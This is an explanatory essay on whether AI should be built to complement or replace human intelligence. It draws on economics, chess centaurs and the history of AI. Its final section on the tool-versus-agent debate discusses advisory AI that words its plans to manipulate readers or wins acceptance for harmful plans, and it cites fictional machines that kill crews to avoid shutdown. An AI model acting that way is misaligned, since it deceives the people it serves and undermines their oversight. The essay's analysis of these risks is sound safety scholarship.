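# Should AI support human intelligence or replace it?

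## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Researchers have disagreed about its purpose since the field began. The Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the field's founding event, set out to describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to strengthen human thinking instead. *Participatory AI* (2025), a paper on the Scandinavian approach to designing technology, contrasts these two aims, calling them artificial intelligence and intelligence augmentation.

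A claim in line with Engelbart's view is now common in economics, company statements and design guides. Its supporters say that useful AI mostly does work for people and extends what they can do, so people should describe and build it as a complement to human intelligence, not a copy or substitute. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the design movement of that name, states the claim in nearly those words.

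That sentence contains three claims, each of which can be true or false separately. The first is a description of most useful AI as execution-oriented, meaning that it carries out tasks whose purpose a person has set, whatever its inner workings. The second is a prediction that this will last as AI improves. The third is a recommendation to build and talk about AI in this way.

Some authors hold all three. In May 2026 a product manager at Microsoft and a professor at Linköping University published *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*. They argue that language models, the software behind chatbots, work because human writing contains the structure of human understanding, which the models learn and extend. They consider the models' trouble combining concepts in new ways a "structural boundary" that better engineering will not remove. They also think mistaking AI for a rival intelligence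 is the central risk to society.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson accept the recommendation but not the rest of the claim. According to MIT Sloan's *What is machine usefulness?*, they think current efforts mostly pursue "machine intelligence", meaning machines that think like people and outperform them, and that developers ought to pursue "machine usefulness" instead. Their account of current efforts is nearly the opposite of the description, at least regarding developers' aims. The recommendation more or less requires this difference, because nobody would need to recommend that AI complement people if it could do nothing else.

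### What would count as replicating human intelligence

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "replicate". A machine might copy how the mind works, match the mind's results in a different way, do work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do, or have goals of its own. "Replicative AI", meaning AI built to match human abilities, is too vague unless the speaker says which of these they mean.

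Experts disagree even about the inner workings of brains and AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that brains are literally computers, as he told the Harvard Gazette in *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025). MIT's Poggio Lab, introducing an interview with him, reports the further view that language models are real intelligence, not an imitation of it. The Microsoft authors flatly deny that last view.

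Matching people's results is also different from taking their jobs. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of test results. Companies are nonetheless thinking about the job market. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly by a standard of economic work, as the news site EconoTimes noted in October 2026. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who warned in 2022 of a "Turing Trap" for economies that build AI to imitate people, uses "human-like AI" for much the same goal, AI meant to match people across most tasks.

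A machine can be quite unlike a mind and still replace a worker. A pocket calculator adds by switching currents in circuits, without understanding what the numbers stand for, and nobody thinks it wants anything. But people used to do arithmetic for a living, including Dorothy Vaughan, Lessie Hunter and Vivian Adair, whom NASA employed as "computers". In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) treats the replacement of such workers by digital machines as a case of harmful displacement.

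A chatbot can replace a copywriter whether or not it understands what it writes, because the customer is paying for the copy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) wrote in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that systems like ChatGPT "do not think, reason or understand", and he predicted in the same article that some jobs will disappear. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) name copywriting as work where technology easily substitutes for people. They cite a finding by Demirci and colleagues that freelance postings in writing and programming fell by about 21%.

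Floridi had drawn the underlying distinction years earlier in *Children of the fourth revolution* (2011), written after IBM's Watson program beat human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy!. AI as a branch of engineering tries to *reproduce* the results of intelligent behaviour by non-biological means, while AI as a branch of cognitive science tries to *produce* a non-biological equivalent of intelligence itself. Floridi judged the engineering project a huge success and the cognitive science project "a dismal disappointment".

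A dishwasher makes the difference plain in *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Nobody builds a robot to stand at the sink. Engineers put a simple machine in a closed box that suits its limited abilities, and the plates come out clean. Floridi thinks that people have been doing this to the whole world, filling it with data and sensors until statistical programs can deliver a translation without any grasp of meaning. (Floridi also worries about where that leads: people might end up building round-walled houses to suit their robot vacuum cleaners.)

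Floridi uses "reproductive" AI to mean AI that carries out tasks, such as a dishwasher or a translation program, and resembles people only in its results. "Productive" AI would be an artificial mind. The terms are easy to confuse because "reproductive" sounds like AI that replicates people. Floridi says reproductive AI "regularly outperforms and replaces human intelligence", so a reader can accept his description and still expect a great deal of replacement.

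François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, cut the field differently. The essay *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, which appeared in the newsletter *Sparks in the Wind* in November 2022, names three kinds of AI:

- *Cognitive automation* puts human skills and concepts into software, through hand-written rules or through training on many examples, and uses the software for tasks that people normally do. Chollet placed nearly all AI of the time under this heading.
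- *Cognitive assistance* helps people to understand and decide, like an extension of their own minds. The technology is the same and only the use differs: an image generator becomes assistance once a designer's software builds it into the designer's own way of working.
- *Cognitive autonomy* would mean artificial minds that set their own goals and exist for their own sake. Chollet called this science fiction for the foreseeable future.

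Chollet distinguished intelligence from automation by the ability to adapt to the unknown. AI in 2022 could not handle situations that its makers had not planned for, and he expected that extending the same technology would only produce better automation.

That prediction has not held up well. Chollet also created a series of tests for this ability. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In March 2026, Chollet said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that models did badly in such games because they could barely recombine what they knew to make sense of something new. Six months later, the foundation behind the test published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's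 standard setup, where it carries forward notes it selects, and 99.9% in a setup that also preserves its reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester.

Chollet had said in advance that even a near-perfect score would not mean human level, since the games last minutes and a person learns for decades. That is a fair point, but the 2022 essay based its forecast on a sharp divide between automation and adaptation, and the result seriously weakens the case for that divide. The result also fits poorly with Microsoft's structural boundary, because GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and devised its own shorthand for them.

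Nothing in the result shows a model with goals of its own, however. GPT-6 Astra looked for the aim of each game because people had set it to play. "Cognitive autonomy" bundles at least two things, coping with the unknown and wanting something for oneself, and AI can apparently acquire a good deal of the coping without the wanting. (Chollet, incidentally, never treated the description as a reason to stop at automation. The research lab Ndea, which Chollet founded, aims at systems as flexible and inventive as human programmers, according to The Decoder.)

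### Automation, augmentation, and for whom

Automation means a machine takes over a task a person used to do. Augmentation means a person stays involved in the task and does it better, or does more, with the machine. Complementary AI makes human skill more valuable or lets people do what they could not do alone.

Whether a program has these properties depends on who uses it. Guest points out that a numerate adult loses no skill by using a calculator, while a child who has not yet learned to add may use the same calculator to avoid learning.

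"Execution-oriented" is also a loose term, because it covers both tools and agents. Tool AI answers or advises, and leaves the choice and the action to a person. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input. Both carry out a purpose that somebody has set, so the term fits a spellchecker and an agent that runs an entire accounts department overnight equally well. Anyone who says that AI executes tasks "for people" should also say which people. Steele and Cruz quote the economist Ajay Agrawal and colleagues: "One worker's automation is another's augmentation." For example, a shopkeeper who designs a poster with an image generator can do something new, but the designer who used to get the commission has lost it.

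Studies also apply the words "replacement" and "augmentation" to different things, so their percentages need careful reading. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) examined 1,201 comparisons between AI methods and older non-AI methods, and classed 93.4% as replacement and 6.6% as augmentation. In the replacement cases, AI replaced a computational method and may have made the scientist using it more productive, so the figure is not evidence about scientists' jobs. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) counts a redesigned way of working as genuine augmentation only if it brings lasting net value, keeps meaningful human control, makes clear who answers for errors, and leaves people a path to learn and advance. Much of what companies call augmentation would probably fail that standard.

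Experimenters use a narrower measure, human-AI synergy, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is much harder than beating the unaided person. Past teams fell short of it on average, though a reanalysis in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, finds that conclusion too pessimistic. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which calls the same thing complementarity, works out mathematically when it can occur. In this model, synergy is possible only after the AI becomes good enough to help and before it becomes good enough to do the job alone. That range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. An improving AI can pass through the range entirely, which makes synergy a weak basis for the prediction.

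### Complements, substitutes and pay

In economics, a complement raises the value of human work as it gets better or cheaper, and a substitute takes that work's place. Steele and Cruz use a standard formula to make the difference exact. Let A be the amount of AI in an occupation, H the amount of human work and Y the output:

Y = (aA^r + (1−a)H^r)^(1/r)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of AI in production. The number r, which is below 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other. The usual measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r), which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If r is positive, the elasticity is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, as with translation software and human translators at public events. If r is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are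 complements, as with an anaesthetist and monitoring equipment. The anaesthetist needs the equipment to monitor the patient, and extra equipment can't replace the anaesthetist.

To get from output to pay, suppose that employers compete for workers and so pay them what one more unit of human work adds to output. That is the derivative of Y with respect to H:

wage = (1−a) × H^(r−1) × Y^(1−r)

The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, is then the wage times H, divided by Y.

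When a = 0.5, H = 1 and A = 1, output is 1, the wage is 0.50 and the labour share is 50% for any r. If AI improves to A = 4 and r = 0.5, output rises to (0.5 × 2 + 0.5)² = 2.25 and the wage to 0.5 × √2.25 = 0.75. If r = −1 instead, output rises to 1/(0.125 + 0.5) = 1.6 and the wage to 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28. The middle row of the table gives the borderline case, which the formula approaches as r nears 0.

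| r | Elasticity | Output when A = 4 | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 0 (borderline) | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| −1 (complements) | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 80% |

In the row for substitutes, the wage has gone up by half while the labour share has dropped from a half to a third. So a study that finds rising pay and a study that finds a shrinking labour share may both be right about the same economy.

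The AI owners' income triples from 0.50 to 1.50 if the AI is a substitute for human work, but falls to 0.32 if it is a complement. It falls even though the AI is four times as good, because human work has become the scarce input. Total output is also lower with complements than with substitutes. In this simple model, the people who pay for AI therefore have no reason to prefer the kind that the recommendation favours.

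In the formula, improving AI cannot lower the wage as long as a and H stay fixed. For the wage to fall, AI has to take over tasks, which raises its weight a. If a goes from 0.5 to 0.8 while A goes from 1 to 4, with r = 0.5, output rises from 1 to 3.24 and the wage drops from 0.50 to 0.36. New tasks shift the weight back towards people. These are tasks that did not exist before a technology and that require human expertise. Programming became one when machines replaced NASA's human computers, because people had to write the machines' instructions.

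## 1920 to 2017: stories of replacement, plans for partnership and the test of chess

People worried about losing their work to thinking machines before any such machine existed. In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek published a play about this worry, *R.U.R.* (Rossum's Universal Robots). The play gave us the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. In it, a factory assembles Robots from artificial living matter, not metal, and sells them as cheap workers who want nothing for themselves. The factory's manager promises that goods will become so cheap that nobody needs to work, and this largely comes true. People grow idle and stop having children, and governments buy Robots as soldiers. Then a scientist at the factory makes some of the Robots more like people, and a revolt follows. The Robots kill everyone except a builder named Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his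 hands, as they do.

Čapek's Robots replace people in the job market, and do a good deal of harm, long before they have goals of their own. Later films mostly kept the revolt but left out the job losses. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and kills most of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network called Skynet comes to treat all people, not just the enemy, as a threat and starts a nuclear war. Both machines start out doing tasks people gave them, so they would count as execution-oriented AI until things go wrong.

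In the late 1940s and around 1950, British newspapers warned both that thinking machines would make essential workers redundant and that people might die out as victims of their own inventions, according to a history on the blog of Oxford University Press (2018). When the pilot model of the ACE, a computer that the mathematician Alan Turing had designed, went on show in 1950, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

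In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted their findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| AI that fulfils one's desires | People becoming redundant to each other |
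| Power over others | AI turning against its makers |

In their account, control links each hope to its fear. The factory manager's promise in *R.U.R.* is the second hope, and it turns into the second fear and then the fourth as people lose control of the Robots. None of the eight hopes and fears is about people working alongside machines, with each doing part of the job.

### The argument from fiction

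Some critics treat this history as a reason to dismiss the fears. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that a machine told to make paperclips could use up the world's resources doing so. A commentator in City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* calls this "very early science fiction", straight out of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a poem of 1797. Roger Clarke, writing in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, also wants to return the robot apocalypse to "pop sci-fi". Clarke argues for "complementary artefact intelligence", meaning machines that do what people do badly or cannot do, within systems that include both people and machines.

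But people who built and studied computers had the same worry. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, argued in the journal *Science* that a machine does not have to be hostile to be dangerous. If it acts too fast for people to interfere, and the purpose we give it is not quite the one we want, we may not be able to stop it in time. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, added in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control.

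All three referred to fiction. Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and Wiener retold *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. Good remarked that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously, and later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. The commentator in City AM is therefore right about the ideas' link to fiction, but that link doesn't settle whether they are true. In the poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, an enchanted broom keeps fetching water because the apprentice doesn't know how to stop it. Wiener used the story to illustrate his claim that real machines carry out the instructions they get, and that instructions rarely cover everything people want. Anyone who thinks this claim is false needs evidence about machines, because the poem's age has no bearing on it.

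A better complaint is that fiction is a poor guide to what is likely, because writers need something to go wrong. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal calls Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics "a storytelling device" and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them. Fiction alone is not a good reason to fear AI or to feel safe from it.

The hope of a life free of work comes from fiction as much as the fear of an uprising does. Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War* (1984) described tournaments for computer-assisted chess players fourteen years before Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played such a match. If coming from science fiction discredits an idea, it discredits partnership too. Daily Friend's *Sci-fi grokked AI when your grandpa was still young* (2026) draws a more sensible lesson from this history, which is that AI is not a new concept,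 so novelists have had a long time to think about it, and the philosophical questions they raised are still open.

### Imitating the mind or helping it

Researchers were meanwhile writing down what they wanted computers to become. In 1950 Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The game tests likeness in results only, since the judge never learns how the machine produces its answers. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and suggested chess as one place to start. (Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" takes its name from this aim.)

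In the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to bring ten people together for two months. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They planned to simulate each mental ability from an exact description, which comes closer to copying how people think than Turing's game does. Neither document has much to do with job losses.

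In 1956 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby suggested instead that a machine could amplify intelligence, much as an engine amplifies muscle power. He saw solving a problem as largely a matter of selecting the right answer from many wrong ones. A person who can specify what would count as right can leave the selecting to a machine, which may find answers its designer could not. Clarke, like many others, names Ashby as a founder of "augmented intelligence". But in Ashby's scheme the person may do nothing except set the criterion, which is execution-oriented AI and hardly a partnership. The two camps were also fairly close socially. Shannon and McCarthy edited the volume in which Ashby's essay on the intelligence amplifier appeared.

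J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, worked out what a partnership would need. He could find no study of how scientists spend their thinking time, so he recorded his own in the spring and summer of 1957. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85% of that time went into getting ready to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the answer at once when they were finished. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable and then a few seconds learning what he wanted to know. He noticed with some embarrassment that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

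Licklider admitted that he had a tiny sample, since he had observed only himself, but he drew a clear division of labour from what he recorded. People would set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the very rare situations that no program covered. Computers would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the other clerical work between decisions. They might also help with diagnosis and recognising patterns, but only in a secondary role.

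Licklider based his case for this division on the differences between people and computers. People were flexible but slow and error-prone, while computers were fast and accurate but could not depart from their programs. That was true of computers in 1960, but he warned that generalizing about them was risky because their abilities grew almost daily.

Licklider also distinguished partnership from "semi-automatic" systems, which can resemble it. Designers had meant some large control systems of the time to run without people, but kept human operators to help the machine with functions that proved impossible to automate. This distinction is a useful test for any modern product with a "human in the loop", since the person may be there only until engineers can automate the work.

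Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. Partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then there would be "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together made the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", which left open whether they always would. In this founding text of the partnership idea, Licklider thus supported building AI as a complement to people but rejected the prediction that it would always remain one.

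Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) is more concerned with method. Engelbart wanted to improve a whole system of a person, their language, tools, working methods and training, in which a change to one part calls for changes to the others. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He suggested that if all pencils had been like that, people would have written much less and perhaps thought differently. His laboratory later built the computer mouse and an early system of linked documents. Working methods also turned out to be important in chess.

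### Deep Blue and the centaurs

Chess suited both programmes. It had long stood for intelligence, and every game produces a result and a complete record.

Machines were no match for the best players at first. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls playing 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and beating them all. He beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996. IBM then doubled the machine's processing power, and it won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue examined about 200 million possibilities a second. According to Kasparov, AI researchers were pleased with the result but disappointed in the machine, because they had hoped for one that played like a person, with intuition and creativity. He compared the $10 million machine's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock.

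After the defeat, Kasparov wondered what would happen if people and machines played on the same side, and in June 1998 he tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a PC running a chess engine, a program that analyses positions and proposes moves. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. The engines caught tactical blunders, which left the players free to think about strategy, and he felt that creativity counted for more. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but the match with engines ended 3–3. Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. These were only a few games, but they suggest that the engines replaced a skill in which Kasparov was stronger and made up for Topalov's weakness in it.

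In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, where people could team up with any players or computers. Players call a team of a person and an engine a centaur. Kasparov reports that a strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, a chess supercomputer. That is human-AI synergy in the strict sense, since the team also played better than the person could have alone. Several groups of grandmasters entered, each using more than one computer. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and were very good at getting them to analyze the right positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine beats a strong player with a machine if the weak player has a better process for working with it.

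One tournament is weak evidence for a rule, but a larger study supports part of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed 112 players through tournaments held between 2000 and 2017. Some were ordinary tournaments, some were for centaurs, and in others engines played by themselves after people had chosen and adjusted them.

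In ordinary chess, a player rated one standard deviation higher, about 183 points, was 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur chess that advantage practically vanished. Unusually bad moves became about one-sixth as common, and unusually good ones less than half as common. Skill at choosing, adjusting and working with engines did create lasting differences, but it was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at chess.

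So in these tournaments, the engines made a grandmaster's skill nearly worthless and increased the value of a different skill, which some amateurs happened to have. Whether that counts as complementary AI depends on which of these skills a player had. Krakowski and colleagues compared players with one another and did not measure whether a centaur beats an engine playing alone, so their results can't show how long centaurs kept their edge.

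### How the human share shrank

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis from 2013, compared teams from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with engines playing alone. It used a much newer engine, Stockfish 4, to check the moves in about 850 performances by the teams and as many by the engines. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Apparently the teams found the best move more often but made bigger errors when they missed it. They therefore had only a partial advantage, even in the years that made centaurs famous. An entry built on Hydra, the machine that had done so badly in 2005, won the second tournament of the series.

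By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others were struggling to see any major advantage for centaurs. In 2017 an engine named Zor won a freestyle event called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. Kasparov said that year he was still confident that a team with the right operator could outperform the top machines.

People kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, the American winner of the 32nd world championship, describes what people could still add. In one game, the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a certainly drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence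 champion with a new idea he described as "human inspired and computer confirmed".

Ideas of this kind became very hard to find after the arrival of engines based on neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples. In the world final, Edwards tried to beat Sergey Osipov by manoeuvring slowly behind a fixed wall of pawns, hoping that the plan was too long for an engine to detect. He took 37 moves to provoke a single pawn advance. The next stage would have needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty. He tried something else, but the game was still drawn.

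That final ran from 2020 to 2022. Edwards took the title with two wins and fourteen draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that one win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games produced only one ordinary win, by Osipov.

According to Gian-Maria Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), the next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and ten wins, all because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, had died. Ten people shared the title. The federation could not find the usual seventeen qualified players willing to enter the following final, so it started that one with fifteen. By the time of Tani's report for 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all of them drawn.

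Chess between two nearly faultless sides probably ends in a draw, so even a better engine could not win many of these games, and a draw does not prove that the person did nothing. The Spectator notes that the organisers of the main engine championship have their programs start from lopsided positions to get around this. The correspondence finals also have no official entry by an unaided engine for comparison. They do show that some of the most dedicated centaur players in the world, with years to think, can no longer add enough to beat one another. In ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018), an enthusiast still insisted that the engine does not do all the work, though the company was selling a database of correspondence games at the time.

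### How far the lesson carries

In freestyle chess, human-machine teams could expect to beat an engine alone for about twelve years at most, from 2005 to 2017. Correspondence players kept finding winning ideas for perhaps a few years longer. Kasparov thinks matches between people and machines were interesting only from 1994 to 2004, and in the book that Collins reviews in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, he calls the time of real competition a tiny dot on the historical timeline. Partnership remained useful for only a decade or so after that.

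This is a problem for anyone who uses the 2005 tournament as a guide to the future. *AI Should Augment Human Intelligence, Not Replace It* (De Cremer and Kasparov, 2021) uses the story of the two amateurs to argue that people and AI will do best together. It appeared four years after Zor's victory but does not mention that the advantage had faded. The story is good evidence that working methods matter while both sides have something to add, but it does not show how long that will last.

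Engines have also taught chess players, and they continued to do so after becoming stronger than people. A child in a country without good coaches can now practise against a world-class opponent at home. Kasparov credits software and databases for the growing number of very young grandmasters. Chess computers helped players improve where human training partners were scarce, although people who trained on them did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes. The overall effect is harder to see. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) examined more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that most of the improvement was steady over four decades, with no distinct jump when powerful PCs or neural-network engines arrived. Training with engines has value in competition only because ordinary tournaments ban engines during play. Spectators want to watch people play chess, while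 few customers mind whether a person prepares their tax returns.

Other work may not follow the same path as chess. The rules of chess fix the goal, so the goal-setting that Licklider gave to people never came up. Both players also see the whole board, and Krakowski and colleagues accept that chess is better defined and less uncertain than most business decisions. A centaur's only task is to find the next move, whereas a job usually contains many tasks, and somebody who adds nothing to one of them may still be needed for the others.

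De Cremer and Kasparov make a similar distinction between closed systems, with clear rules and no outside influences, and open ones, where people must imagine, anticipate and judge changing situations. They think AI suits the first and people the second. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that people will stay better at open tasks. Kasparov had pointed out in 2010 that poker might seem safe from computers because of its hidden cards and bluffing, but that programs were getting better at it. In January 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit poker. GPT-6 Astra's success in games without instructions, where it had to work out the aim itself, makes the distinction even harder to rely on.

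Edwards calls correspondence chess the canary in the coal mine, and predicts that accountants, doctors, lawyers and even taxi drivers will find their professions under stress within a decade. His evidence comes entirely from chess, which is not enough to support a date for any of these professions. It does support the narrower point that a team's advantage depends on the machine having weaknesses that the person can cover. In chess, those weaknesses disappeared while the players were still getting better at working with the machine.

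## 2012 to 2019: whether an AI that only advises would be safer than one that acts

A machine that no longer needs human help to do a task well may still need a person to stop it from doing the wrong thing. This reason for partnership was never tested in chess, where a bad move hurts nobody.

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the question of whether an AI that only advises would be safer than one that acts. He did so in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. The institute expected somebody to build an AI far more intelligent than people, which would reshape the world to maximise some measure of success, its "utility function". It hoped to work out a utility function that people could live with before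 that happened. Karnofsky considered this a terrible bet. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

He preferred software of a familiar kind. Google Maps scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to the second of two steps:

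1. Both work out which action, A, would do most to raise some quantity, P, given a fixed set of data, D.
2. The tool shows its user a summary of A, its likely effects and the alternatives. The agent carries out A.

For a mapping tool, the action A is a route, the parameter P might be speed, and the data D covers the road network and the traffic. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to make P high in the real world, so Karnofsky saw no reason for the tool to deceive anyone. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played Jeopardy!, but it could just as easily have listed its best answers with a score for each.

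Some people had told Karnofsky that a very capable AI would have to improve itself, and would become an agent by doing so. He replied that the self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Others said that a good adviser must gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could recommend collecting more data and explain why, and that people could stop reviewing some of these recommendations once they had proved reliable. So he, like Licklider, accepted that the person's role could shrink.

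He had a weaker answer to the worry that people would build agents anyway to gain power before their rivals did. He said this called for security measures against reckless builders. Such measures may be needed, but they leave the incentive to build agents unchanged.

### Whether people can check the advice

The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, accepted that an advisory system might turn out to be the best design, but in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) he denied that it would be an easy one. Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the result of each and reports the best. No real planner can do that. Researchers took about thirty years to establish that twenty moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube, and they did it by inventing new methods rather than trying every possibility. A program that plans better than people would have to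 do similar original research, which people might not be able to follow.

If someone asks Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a future system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm just by thinking about it that the protein will fold as predicted. A person who approves such a plan is trusting it without having verified it.

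This objection is weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find. Anyone can check two factors of a number by multiplying them, and a laboratory can test the protein without understanding it. A plan to reorganise an economy cannot be tested this way, and people would most want an adviser cleverer than themselves for plans of that kind.

Requiring a user's approval works best against blatant errors. In Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, one of which is to kill everyone. Any user would reject that plan. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on AI risk, was more worried about an AI that understands people fairly well. She pointed out in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) that its errors would be subtle, and that it would have to summarise a large and complicated future in a short conversation. It could highlight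 a troubling detail only if it already suspected that people would mind.

If an AI is required to make its plans understandable, it may choose its words for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain, and the patient despairs and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Karnofsky suggested displaying plans through a fixed procedure that did not aim at any effect. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes there is something readable to display. In AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that they used as a test case, nobody would know what the internal representations referred to.

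In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) offered a partial solution by separating good advice from advice designed to win acceptance. Suppose a manager asks a program how to raise profits. If the program scores each message by what happens after the manager reads it, it will favour persuasive messages. If it instead scores each plan by what would happen if the manager carried it out, making a plan more persuasive does not raise its score. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour programs that persuade.

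YouTube's recommendation software supports that concession. It used to predict which video a viewer would choose next. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions), an essay by Gwern Branwen, describes how engineers replaced it with a method that also takes account of each recommendation's later effects. One of the engineers called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The program still only recommends videos, so by Karnofsky's definition it has not carried out anything, but it now chooses recommendations partly for their effect on what users do later.

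### Whether the danger starts before anyone reads the answer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared four designs. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* pursues aims, possibly long-range ones, without waiting for commands. A *tool* is a system not designed to pursue goals.

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought it was not obvious that the oracle was the safest of these designs, even though it does the least. An oracle that works perfectly gives enormous power to whoever asks the questions. A genie might follow the exact words of a command and miss the intention, but it could also describe its plan before acting, which would provide much of what Karnofsky wanted. A sovereign does not depend on one person's orders, which is an advantage if that person is a tyrant but a serious drawback if the sovereign's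 own aims are wrong. The designs can also perform one another's functions. For example, an oracle could supply the blueprint for a genie.

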